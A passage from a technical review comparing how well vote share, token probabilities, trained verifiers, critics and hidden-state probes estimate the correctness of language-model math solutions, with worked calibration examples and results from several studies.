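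Bahuguna's margins don't show when the policy settled on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used small classifiers trained on internal activations to locate that point in reasoning models, and they detected it in over 90% of solutions in most settings. Not every policy has such a point. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) looks for a position after which token uncertainty stops helping to predict failure, but in some settings the signal keeps improving until the end of the solution. Bahuguna cites a count of 14 model-dataset combinations with such a position and 9 without.

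Averaging over the whole solution includes the earlier choices but mixes them with much ordinary prose. Bahuguna's solutions averaged 602 tokens. In a subsample, mean entropy was 0.2232 over all tokens, 0.2237 without the answer token, and 0.0536 at the answer token. The whole-solution average therefore almost entirely measures how predictable the wording is.

### Likelihood and voting as estimators

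Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, compare the two approaches by splitting their expected squared error into two parts. Estimation error comes from having only n samples. Model error is what would remain if the policy's probabilities were known exactly. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, p the total probability of the answer, and s the probability of one particular solution. The errors are

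vote share: p(1 − p)/n + (p − y)²

solution probability: (1 − s)ⁿ × s(2y − s) + (s − y)²

with estimation error first and model error second in each line. The derivation assumes independent samples from a fixed policy. It also assumes that a solution gets its exact probability as its confidence if it is among the samples, and zero otherwise.

The estimation error of vote share shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while that of solution probability shrinks exponentially. Zhou and colleagues conclude that solution probability converges faster but usually has the larger model error, and they prove this for an idealised case.

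The faster convergence helps little for long solutions. For a correct answer with p = 0.4 and ten samples, vote share has an estimation error of 0.024 and a model error of 0.36. A correct 200-token solution with s = 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ has a model error of almost 1 because its confidence is near zero, and the factor (1 − s)ⁿ takes about a billion samples to fall by half. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage disappears when probabilities are very low.

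They remedy this by discarding the least likely sampled solutions, then adding up the probabilities of all distinct remaining solutions that share an answer. This sum approaches the same total probability as vote share, so it has the same model error. On four math benchmarks, with the 7-billion-parameter model InternLM2-Math-Plus, the method matched the best accuracy of plain voting with 50 to 71% fewer samples. Its ECE averaged 0.124, compared with 0.134 for vote share.

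Perplexity alone had an average ECE of 0.731. Accuracy fell from 47% on MATH to 6% on AIME, while ECE rose from 0.49 to 0.89. If the confidence was too high throughout, it averaged about 0.95 on both benchmarks, so it barely changed with problem difficulty. A raw solution probability would have been near zero, so this experiment must have used a length-normalised version, which the formula above doesn't describe. A geometric mean near 0.95 means only that the typical token was easy to predict. That also helps explain why the untrained averages had such poor Brier scores on GSM8K in the 2024 comparison.

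### Reasoning models

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight solutions to each of 1,171 problems from eight models. Two Qwen3 models are counted twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off, which allows the two modes to be compared with identical weights.

For each model, Althoubi fitted a linear predictor of correctness on MATH-500 from six signals, including agreement, solution length and the log-probability of the answer. In Qwen3-8B, the weight on log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. Althoubi's interpretation is that, with reasoning on, a high probability reflects how firmly the chain of reasoning had committed to its answer, even if that answer was wrong.

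The weight is weaker evidence than it looks because it describes what log-probability adds once the other five signals are known. A negative weight therefore doesn't mean that high-probability answers are more often wrong overall. Althoubi also gives no confidence intervals for the weights. In Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative both with reasoning (−0.379) and without (−0.080). The 8B result isn't isolated, though, since the weight was negative in all four reasoning models and positive in three of the four others.

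*ThinkRouter* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning models that receive a blend of likely tokens at each step instead of one sampled token. In most cases, the reasoning behind wrong answers contained fewer low-confidence steps than the reasoning behind right ones.

Token entropy was also unstable in Althoubi's study. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, entropy at the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.389 on MATH-500, worse than guessing, and 0.803 on AIME. Someone who used MATH-500 to decide whether high or low entropy indicates a correct answer would have made the wrong choice for AIME. Entropy over the eight sampled answers, which measures disagreement between solutions, had an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879 for every model.

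Althoubi then tested whether weighting samples by confidence could improve a vote. Seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks made 280 combinations, and none was significantly better than plain voting after correction for multiple tests. The methods used all six signals, not only token probabilities.

This result mostly shows that the weights rarely matter with eight samples. Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. They differed in 1,010 cases, fewer than four per combination, and even four wins out of four wouldn't be significant at the 5% level. The weighted vote was right in 56.3% of those 1,010 cases, so a small benefit remains possible. Althoubi didn't test methods that discard low-confidence solutions before the vote.

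### Evidence that token probabilities help

Kang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write 64 solutions to each MATH problem and returned the one with the highest self-certainty. Accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 49.1% for taking the first solution with an answer and 52.0% for taking the one with the lowest perplexity. Since the choice is among solutions to the same problem, self-certainty must carry some information about which are right. Plain voting did better, at 63.4%, and a vote weighted by self-certainty rank reached 64.1%. The weighted vote's figure uses the best of several settings for how strongly rank counts, so part of the 0.7-point gain may come from tuning.

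Self-certainty also helped with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On medium-difficulty MATH problems, choosing the most self-certain of 64 solutions gave 84.1% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for the first answer. The commitment objection applies less to self-certainty than to answer probability, because self-certainty covers the whole chain.

*Deep Think with Confidence* reports that filtering solutions by local confidence raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 97.0% to 99.9% at 512 samples. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gain is about one problem. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) plotted the same kind of confidence for three AIME 2024 problems, with 32 solutions each, and the average curves for right and wrong solutions overlapped heavily.

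*PiCSAR* (2025) provides more favourable evidence for answer probability. It recomputes the probability of the final answer after each sentence of the reasoning. Solutions tended to be more accurate when a larger share of their sentences brought that probability to a peak. How the probability changes during the solution can therefore be informative even if its final value is close to 1.

P(True) gave the largest single improvement, although not on mathematics. Phalod (2026) tested it in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* on multiple-choice questions that the models answered without written reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for confidence based on each option's mean log-probability. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them gave 0.753 without a second prompt. On TruthfulQA,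 which tests common misconceptions, the sum did better than P(True), with 0.742 against 0.667.

P(True) was worse than mean log-probability for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B on both benchmarks. That model chose the right option on only 28% of the ARC questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the format may not suit a model trained to reason before answering. Phalod also found cases where P(True) improved AUROC but made ECE or the Brier score worse.

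### Why the results differ

These studies differ in whether the policy reasons before it answers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used held-out questions to recalibrate the option-letter probabilities of four models that answered without reasoning. The recalibrated probabilities had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80 on two multiple-choice benchmarks. In reasoning models, correctness explained a median of only 0.6% of the variance in the same kind of measure. A reasoning model resolves most of its uncertainty when it samples a chain of reasoning, so the answer's probability reflects little of the uncertainty it would show if the model answered directly.

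Token probabilities vary with question difficulty, which raises AUROC when answers to different questions are pooled but doesn't help to choose among answers to the same question. Kang and colleagues, for example, found that average self-certainty fell as MATH problems became harder.

Bahuguna used the same answer margins to compare correct and wrong solutions across all questions and within the same question. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct solutions and 76.2% of wrong ones had a margin above 10, a difference of 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). Within the same question, the difference was −1.4 points (interval −5.0 to 2.2). So the margin weakly predicted which questions the policy would get right, but did not detectably predict which of its answers to a given question were correct. Kumaran's higher AUROC doesn't conflict with this, because that study had only one answer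 per question.

Other token-level measures do give some indication of which solutions to a question are right. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same question, across nine models and four benchmarks. P(True) was higher for the right solution in 62.3% of pairs, and the geometric mean probability in 59.0%. The figure was only 52.2% for a rating of 0 or 1 written out by the model, even though this rating had the lowest ECE of all the methods after recalibration, at 0.005. With ten samples, weighting votes by P(True) improved accuracy by an average of 1.1% relative to plain voting. Separate tests of 280 combinations could easily miss a gain of that size, so it is compatible with Althoubi's null result.

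A confidence score can also reflect the length of a solution. Althoubi found that length alone predicted correctness on MATH-500 with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929, with shorter solutions more likely to be right. DeepConf's score is the minimum of a moving average, and a longer solution has more chances to reach a low value, so the score can fall with length even if no passage is unusually uncertain. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examines this score for that reason. Mean log-probability, by contrast, tended to be higher for longer solutions in Kang and colleagues' tests on recent competition problems, while self-certainty hardly changed with length.

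## Learned verifiers and value models: predicting verified success

A policy learns its token probabilities by predicting text, so any information they contain about correctness is a by-product, whereas a learned verifier is trained on correctness labels. In the simplest case, each training solution is labelled 1 if its final answer passed the automatic check and 0 if it failed. The trained verifier gives scores between 0 and 1, such as 0.7. Whether 0.7 means a 70% chance of passing the check depends on how training penalises errors.

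### From 0/1 labels to a probability

Take all the training solutions that a verifier cannot tell apart. Let p be the share of them that are right, and v the score the verifier gives to all of them. With cross-entropy, the usual penalty, the average loss and its slope are

L(v) = −p log v − (1 − p) log(1 − v)

dL/dv = (v − p) / (v(1 − v))

The slope is negative when v is below p and positive when v is above it, so the loss is lowest at v = p. Squared error has the same minimum:

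p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on v, and the other is zero when v = p, so the average loss is lowest there. Statisticians call losses with this property proper. Absolute error is not proper. If p is 0.4, its average is 0.4 + 0.2v, which is lowest at v = 0, so training would push the score to 0 even though 40% of the solutions are right.

Scores between 0 and 1 for a finished solution come from differences the verifier can't detect. In the divisibility example, suppose a verifier detects only whether a solution subtracts the numbers it counted twice. The four right solutions do this, and so do the three that ended in 46 or 48 because of an arithmetic slip. The ideal score is 4/7, or 0.57, for each of these seven and 0 for the three that ended in 53. These scores are calibrated, even though solutions ending in 46 and 47 get the same score.

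For a half-finished solution, p is the share of continuations that succeed, so the ideal output is the probability of success. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) notes that this probability is called the value function in reinforcement learning.

### What the guarantee requires

The argument assumes that the verifier can represent the right score for every group of solutions. If it can't, minimising a proper loss can produce a miscalibrated predictor, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*. In their example, a measurement x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 1 for one class, and anywhere between −1 and 3 for the other. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, which is wrong almost everywhere.

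They also prove that a predictor is close to calibrated if no smooth adjustment of its outputs would noticeably reduce its loss. A large neural network could learn such an adjustment with a few extra layers, so they expect that adjusting a well-trained network's outputs would reduce its loss very little. But the condition has to hold for the loss on new data. A verifier that has memorised its training answers can have a very low training loss and still be badly calibrated on new problems.

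The mix of problems must also stay the same for the scores to remain accurate. Suppose a closing line that double-checks the answer is four times as common in right solutions as in wrong ones. If half of the training solutions are right, the odds that a solution with this line is right are 4 to 1, so the ideal score is 0.8. On harder problems, where only 10% of solutions are right, the odds are 4 × 1/9, or a probability of 0.31. The verifier will still output 0.8 if nothing else in its input has changed. Park and colleagues found that off-the-shelf PRMs overestimate success, especially on hard problems and for weak policies.

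### What each kind of score predicts

| Verifier | Training label | Event the ideal score gives the probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | Whether the solution's final answer matched | This solution's verified success |
| PRM with human labels | Whether a person judged the step correct | A person would judge this step correct |
| PRM with rollout labels | Share of continuations that succeeded | Verified success if the policy used for labelling continues |
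| Probe on hidden states | Whether the answer just reached is correct | That answer is correct |
| Critic | Whether the solution eventually succeeded | Verified success if the current policy continues |
| Generative verifier trained on outcomes | Whether the solution's final answer matched | Verified success, after undoing any rescaling |
| Language model prompted to judge | None | None |

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set the pattern for outcome verifiers. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on GSM8K, drew 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the labels. A solution with two errors that cancel out is thus labelled correct. The verifier predicts after every token whether the final answer will be correct. Its score partway through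 a solution therefore estimates the probability that the solution will reach the right answer, so the verifier is also a value model for the policy that wrote the training solutions.

*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) trains a verifier on 16 solutions to each MATH training problem, sampled from the same policy and by the same procedure as the solutions it will judge in use. This removes one source of miscalibration, though the problems in use may still differ from those in training.

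What a PRM's score means depends on who or what labelled the steps. Human labellers judge the step itself. The line 33 + 20 = 53 is correct arithmetic and a sensible step in the divisibility problem, so a PRM trained on human labels should score it near 1. But the policy may stop there and return 53, so the success probability could be much lower. A wrong step should score low, but the success probability could be higher if the policy tends to notice and fix the error.

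Rollout labels come from running continuations from a step in a solution. If the label is the share of continuations that succeed, it directly estimates the probability of success, p. If the step is instead marked right when at least one of eight continuations succeeds, the target becomes 1 − (1 − p)⁸. When p is 0.3, a process reward model (PRM) that fits those labels perfectly will output 0.94.

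A critic is a value model that learns alongside a policy during reinforcement learning, which rewards the policy for solutions that pass the check. Training uses the critic's forecast as a baseline and can reinforce results that exceed it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unlocking the Critic* that when the reward is 1 or 0 and training does not discount later rewards, the critic's target at every token is the final outcome, and its ideal output is the probability of success.

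The reward scale determines how to convert a critic's output into a probability. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the ideal output is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the answer is right. It converts the critic's output V back to a probability with (V + 1)/2. An output of 0.8 means a 90% chance, and an output of 0 means 50%.

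### Combining step scores

A PRM gives many scores per solution, and users often reduce them to one by taking the minimum or the product. In general, neither is a probability of success.

Suppose a value model gives exact success probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and finally 1 as a solution is written. The product is 0.18 and the minimum is 0.4, but the finished solution is certainly correct. Each score already reflects the steps so far and all the ways the solution might continue, so the latest score is the current probability of success. Multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty several times.

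The product makes more sense with human step labels. If each score is the probability that its step is correct given that all earlier steps are, then by the chain rule the product is the probability that every step is correct. Ordinary step scores needn't be conditional in this way. If ten steps each score 0.95, their product is 0.60. But if the only doubt is whether the solution is based on a misreading of the problem, the steps are all right or all wrong together, and the probability that all are correct is 0.95. The minimum score is exact in this case, but it is far too high if the doubts are independent.

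A flawed solution can reach the right answer, so even an accurate probability that every step is right is not the probability of verified success. The product of the step scores also falls with length, from 0.82 after ten steps to 0.45 after forty if each step scores 0.98. These combined scores may still rank solutions well, but anyone who wants a probability has to calibrate them on labelled outcomes.

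### The same text under two policies

A half-finished solution to the divisibility problem might end with 33 + 20 = 53. A strong policy would then subtract the 6 and reach 47 in, say, 90% of its continuations, and a weak policy in only 30%. The text's probability of success therefore depends on which policy continues it, but a value model that sees only the problem and the text has to give a single number for both policies.

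A value model trained on continuations from the strong policy should output 0.9, which is three times the weak policy's success rate. One trained on an equal mix of continuations from both policies should output 0.6. That estimate is calibrated over the mix, because 60% of all the continuations succeed, but it is off by 0.3 for each policy. By the sampling formula given earlier, a 99% chance of at least one correct continuation requires 2 samples from the strong policy and 13 from the weak one. An estimate of 0.6 gives 6 samples for either policy, which is four more than the strong policy needs and leaves the weak one with only an 88% chance of at least one correct continuation.

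Which policy wrote a finished solution matters only for the parts the verifier can't check. Among solutions that look alike to the verifier, those written by a stronger policy may be right more often.

Giving a value model information about the policy reduces its error. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 predict how often an 8-billion-parameter model would succeed from partial solutions, and measured the actual rate by running several continuations. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164 without information about the policy and 0.129 when the prompt gave its size and average success rate. A critic trained on this policy's outcomes had much lower error, 0.058 without the information and 0.051 with it. The information reduced the critic's error less, presumably because the critic had already learned most of it in training.

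In *V₀*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a value model a list of problems the policy has tried, with the result of each. The model uses this list to predict the policy's success on a new problem before the policy starts writing. For two of three policies in training, its mean squared calibration error was lower than an ordinary value model's (0.072 against 0.113, and 0.099 against 0.140). For the other policy, both models had an error of 0.098. The list also improved ranking early in training, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 in the first pass through the data, against 0.64 to 0.73 for the ordinary model.

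A fixed verifier's calibration can also drift as the policy it scores changes. Li and colleagues froze a critic, chose a cutoff so that it accepted about as many solutions as the automatic check, and trained the policy against its verdicts. At the start, the critic accepted 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points more solutions than the check did. After 300 training steps, the excess was 4.5 to 5.4 points, and the same cutoff let through more wrong solutions. The critic's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks correct solutions above wrong ones, showed no significant decline.

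### Verifiers against voting

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier scored 100 solutions per problem and returned the highest-scoring one. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Their baseline was a single answer from a fine-tuned model, not a majority vote, which became a standard baseline only after the 2022 self-consistency paper.

Later that year, *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) compared the two on GSM8K, along with a vote that uses the verifier's scores. The table gives accuracy in percent for three OpenAI models.

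| Policy | Majority vote | Highest verifier score | Vote with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

With the weakest policy, the verifier alone was more accurate than voting, but with the strongest it was 14 points less accurate. Choosing the highest-scoring solution ignores agreement, so it can pick one overrated wrong solution over many correct ones. This risk grows with the number of candidates. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

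Weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, is less sensitive to a single bad score. But after normalisation the totals sum to 1 even if every candidate is wrong, so the winner's share is not necessarily the probability that its answer is correct.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman et al. (2023) trained a process reward model (PRM) on human step labels and scored each solution by the product of its step scores. When they sampled 1,860 solutions per problem, the solution with the highest PRM score was correct on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier and 69.6% for majority voting. Like the GSM8K results, these figures measure how well the scores rank solutions, not how well calibrated they are.

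A verifier no longer needs special training to beat a vote among a few sampled solutions, provided it is stronger than the model that generated them. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) drew four solutions per problem from small open models and prompted a stronger model to check each one whenever the answers differed. Accuracy rose over the vote by 5.0 points on GSM8K, 5.9 on MATH-500 and 3.5 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering-entrance problems. When the small models checked their own solutions with the same prompt, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points, respectively. The small models marked their own reasoning as sound about ten times as often as the stronger model did.

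The checker gives a verdict of "sound" or "flawed" rather than a probability, but Agrawal and colleagues show how to weigh it against the votes. The verdict should overturn the majority only if its likelihood ratio (how much more often right answers receive it than wrong ones) exceeds the ratio of the two answers' odds before checking. Suppose answers with three of four votes are right 75% of the time and answers with one vote are right 15% of the time. Their odds are 3 and 0.18, so a "sound" verdict justifies choosing the minority answer only if right answers receive it more than 17 times as often as wrong ones.

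### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes the policy's internal activations as input. Because it uses one policy's activations, it avoids the ambiguity of a value model that is given only text, but it must be retrained for a different policy.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested probes on six open reasoning models. Such models often reach an answer, write something like "wait", and try another approach. The researchers split the reasoning at these points, used another language model to judge whether each intermediate answer was right, and trained the probe on the activations at the end of each piece. The score therefore estimates the chance that the latest answer is right, though the model may still change that answer.

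On unseen problems from the same benchmarks, the probes' ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 on GSM8K, 0.03 to 0.13 on MATH and 0.08 to 0.14 on AIME. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.7, and the one for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exceeded 0.9 on AIME. Many of the best probes computed only a weighted sum of the activations.

These results are slightly surprising, because the training loss does not have the plain probability as its minimum. Most intermediate answers were right, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues multiplied the loss on right answers by a weight k to balance the two classes. The ideal output then becomes

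kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If 80% of answers are right and k is 0.25, an answer with a true 0.8 chance of being right should get a score of 0.5. The search over training settings also varied the weight and may have undone most of this shift.

The activations predict correctness before the answer appears. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a piece of reasoning and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high enough cut token use by up to 24% without making the answers less accurate. A probe on an ordinary Llama model not trained in long reasoning was much less accurate and less well calibrated.

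### Ratings from a generative verifier

A generative verifier writes an analysis before it gives a score. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to compare two solutions to the same problem and rate each from 0 to 10. Before training, nearly all its ratings were 10, and about half the solutions were right whatever their rating. The ratings were therefore overconfident and barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones.

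Garg and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a cross-entropy reward on 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 math questions, after setting aside a small validation set. They later added coding problems. After training, the ratings spread over the scale, and accuracy at each rating came much closer to the rating. They show this only in a chart, without an ECE, so the remaining error is hard to compare with that of the probes.

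To avoid infinite penalties, the reward converts a rating r into a probability of 0.1 + 0.08r. The best rating for a solution with success probability p is therefore (p − 0.1)/0.08, limited to between 0 and 10. A solution with an 80% chance of success should get 8.75, and one with at least a 90% chance should get 10. Even ideal ratings, divided by 10, would therefore be slightly more extreme than the true probabilities.

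Garg and colleagues chose cross-entropy because, in their experience, squared error often pushes ratings to the extremes. Both losses have the same ideal output, so any difference must arise during training. Squared error worked for Shan and colleagues, whose generative critic also gives scores from 0 to 10. When Garg and colleagues added coding problems to the training, cross-entropy produced ratings bunched around 5, the safest choice for a verifier that can't tell right from wrong. The bunching stopped after they allowed longer analyses and removed the hardest problems.

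### How accurately critics predict success

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured the true success probability at each step of MATH solutions by running 256 continuations. It counted a critic's estimate as accurate if it was within 0.05 of that figure. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the share of accurate estimates rose during training but reached only 65%. Averaging nine continuations gave an accurate estimate in 70 to 90% of cases. For most of training, the critic was also close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

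The critic had looked well trained by the standard measure, explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for, which was between 0.7 and 0.9. But a critic can score well on this measure by learning which problems are hard, without learning which steps are good.

Li and colleagues' results for a 4-billion-parameter policy support this explanation. After 256 tokens, their critic predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.958 across all problems, but only 0.526 among attempts at the same problem. Differences between problems accounted for 99.6% of the variation in its scores. After 4,096 tokens, the AUROC among attempts at the same problem had risen to 0.836, so the critic did learn to judge the reasoning, but only after seeing a lot of it.

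The critic ranked answers well, but its scores were not probabilities. Its output can be any number, and at one point in training 56% of its scores fell outside the range from 0 to 1, even though its AUROC had just improved from 0.923 to 0.930. In the version Li and colleagues eventually used, 8% of scores were still out of range.

This critic also gave lower scores to longer solutions, even among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome. A calibrated critic could do the same if long solutions are more often wrong, because its estimates would have to be lower for long solutions, including those that turn out right. But when Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, the policy's solutions became 73% shorter within 100 steps. Once the policy was rewarded for changing the length of its solutions, length was no longer evidence of failure.

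Larger critics are not necessarily more accurate. Shan and colleagues trained conventional critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, and found almost the same average error at every size but large differences between runs. Generative critics, which reason in writing before giving a score, were more accurate and improved with size. On new problems from the training distribution, the mean squared error was 0.067 for a conventional critic and 0.053 for a generative one, or typical errors of about 0.26 and 0.23 in the success probability. Part of this error comes from noise in the measured success rates. The generative critic picked the best of eight candidate next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the conventional critic and 12.5% for guessing.

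Better training data may still improve conventional critics. Shen and colleagues pretrained theirs on solutions from policies of different strengths, because a single policy produced too few long, correct solutions. For a 35-billion-parameter model, the critic's forecasts before the first token tracked the average results of separate attempts. This confirms that it could tell easy problems from hard ones, which was also the main strength of Li and colleagues' critic.

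## Calibration compared on the same answers

Studies that test only one or two of the estimators differ in policy, problems and temperature, so their calibration errors are hard to compare. Kim and colleagues removed those differences in March 2026 by scoring vote share, token probability and trained verifiers on the same samples. A small trained verifier was better calibrated than vote share over all the sampled solutions, but clearly worse over the single answer returned for each problem.

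### The design

The policy was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model. It wrote 64 solutions to each problem at a temperature of 1.0, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per solution. The problems came from five benchmarks: MATH, AIME, AMC12 (a qualifying contest for AIME), and two collections of olympiad problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. AMC12 contributed 134 problems and each of the others contributed 448. A single solution was correct 68% of the time on MATH, about 40% on OlympiadBench and AMC12, 27% on AIME and 24% on Omni-MATH.

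The main trained verifier was a probe, a two-layer network applied to the policy's hidden state at the last token of the answer. It scores each solution without information about the other 63. Kim and colleagues trained it on 224 problems from DeepMath-103K, a separate collection whose makers had removed problems that appear in the five benchmarks. Each problem had 64 solutions, which gave 14,336 labelled examples. Doubling the number of problems did not improve the probe's Brier score on AIME. The study also included an off-the-shelf PRM with 7 billion parameters.

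### Confidence in every candidate

Each of the 64 candidates gets its own confidence, including those whose answer lost the vote. For vote share, this is the fraction of samples that end in the same answer as the candidate. The last column of the table gives the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the benchmark's average accuracy.

| Benchmark | AUROC, probe | AUROC, vote share | Brier, probe | Brier, vote share | Brier, constant |
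|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.879 | 0.827 | 0.135 | 0.144 | 0.219 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.902 | 0.888 | 0.127 | 0.161 | 0.242 |
| AMC12 | 0.899 | 0.841 | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0.239 |
| AIME | 0.946 | 0.852 | 0.086 | 0.158 | 0.199 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.884 | 0.851 | 0.134 | 0.185 | 0.184 |

(The probe's Brier score of 0.081 on AIME, quoted earlier, comes from a preliminary run.)

The probe does best on every benchmark, narrowly on MATH and by a wide margin on AIME. On Omni-MATH, vote share ranks the candidates well, with an AUROC of 0.851, but it is poorly calibrated, and its Brier score is no better than the constant's.

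Vote share needs many samples to do even this well. Its Brier score on AIME was 0.227 with four samples, worse than the constant forecast, and 0.170 with sixteen. The four-sample score is worse partly because no candidate's vote share can fall below 1/K with K samples, which is 0.25 with four.

These AUROC values pool candidates from all problems, so they partly reflect problem difficulty. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) avoids this by computing AUROC separately for each problem that has both right and wrong samples, then averaging. Its score, based on how often a solution's answer is reproduced, typically reaches only about 0.7 by this measure, but it beats the rival scores in 15 of 20 comparisons. Kim and colleagues report only pooled values, but their probe must have some ability to tell right from wrong solutions to the same problem, because the candidate it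 scored highest was right on 49% of AIME problems, compared with 27% for a random candidate and 36% for the vote winner.

The PRM ranked candidates on Omni-MATH as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.883, but its ECE was 0.216, compared with 0.121 for the probe. Training the probe on this policy's solutions seems to have improved its calibration more than its ranking.

### Confidence in the returned answer

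The probe's confidence in the answer it returns for each problem is the score of its top candidate, and voting's confidence is the winning answer's vote share. The next table compares the ECE of these confidences with the ECE over all candidates.

| Benchmark | Probe, all candidates | Probe, returned answer | Vote share, all candidates | Vote share, returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.073 | 0.185 | 0.115 | 0.126 |
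| AIME | 0.102 | 0.301 | 0.122 | 0.173 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.121 | 0.419 | 0.196 | 0.283 |

Selection raises the error of both estimators, but it raises the probe's far more, so the probe has the lower error over all candidates and the higher error on returned answers. This holds on all three benchmarks. On AIME, the probe's lead in ECE over all candidates is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (0.048), so its Brier score is better evidence for it there. The reversal on returned answers is too large to explain by variation between training runs.

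Token probability had the worst calibration on returned answers, with an ECE of 0.265 on MATH, 0.476 on AIME and 0.627 on Omni-MATH. This fits the commitment objection, because if most answer probabilities are near 1, the highest of 64 will be near 1 on almost any problem.

However, the two estimators can return different answers, and vote share's are less often right even though its confidence is better calibrated. If both were overconfident throughout, the probe's confidence on AIME averaged about 0.79 for answers that were right 49% of the time, and vote share's averaged about 0.53 for answers that were right 36% of the time. The probe is the better choice here for someone who only wants the best answer, but its confidence would be more misleading to someone deciding whether to trust that answer.

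The probe's calibration error also grows with the number of candidates. On Omni-MATH, its ECE was 0.121 with one candidate, 0.230 with four, 0.330 with sixteen and 0.419 with 64. Over the same range, the accuracy of the returned answers rose from 24% to 33%.

Kim and colleagues' Brier scores for returned answers follow a different convention from their scores for candidates. Some exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of (p − y)². With one candidate per problem, where the two sets of scores should match, they are twice as large. Summing the squared error over both outcomes, right and wrong, would produce exactly that factor:

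(p − y)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − y))² = 2(p − y)²

These scores can be compared only with one another. On MATH, the probe's score rose from 0.300 with four candidates to 0.380 with 64, while the off-the-shelf PRM's barely changed, from 0.328 to 0.320. So selection worsens the scores of some verifiers more than others.

### Why taking the best candidate spoils calibration

Suppose there are 19 questions with ten candidate solutions each. On nine easy questions, all ten candidates are right, and the verifier gives each a score of 0.9. On the other ten questions, which are hard, every candidate is wrong, and the verifier gives one candidate per question a score of 0.9 and the other nine a score of 0.

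Across the whole pool, 100 candidates score 0.9. Of these, 90 are right (nine questions with ten candidates each) and 10 are wrong. The other 90 candidates score 0, and all are wrong. The scores are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.

Returning the highest-scoring candidate for each question gives a reported confidence of 0.9 on all 19 questions, but only the nine easy ones are answered correctly, so accuracy is 47% and the ECE is 0.43. Before selection, each easy question supplied ten of the candidates scored 0.9 and each hard question supplied only one. Selection takes one candidate from each question, so the hard questions count for much more than before.

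Vote share does better on this example if the ten wrong solutions to each hard question all end in different answers. It is then 1.0 on the easy questions and 0.1 on the hard ones, which gives an ECE of 0.05. If the ten wrong solutions all end in the same answer, vote share is 1.0 on every question and its ECE is 0.53, worse than the verifier's. So the advantage of vote share for returned answers depends on wrong answers differing from one another.

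A proposition in *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a paper about models that reason at length only on some questions, gives a condition under which selection is harmless. Let q be the reported confidence, and let T be the information that decides whether a candidate is returned. If

P(correct | q, T) = q

then the returned answers are calibrated too. Calibration over the pool only guarantees P(correct | q) = q, without T. In the example, T includes the other nine scores. A candidate scored 0.9 is certainly right if the other nine also have 0.9, and certainly wrong if they have 0. The verifier reports 0.9 in both cases because it scores each candidate alone.

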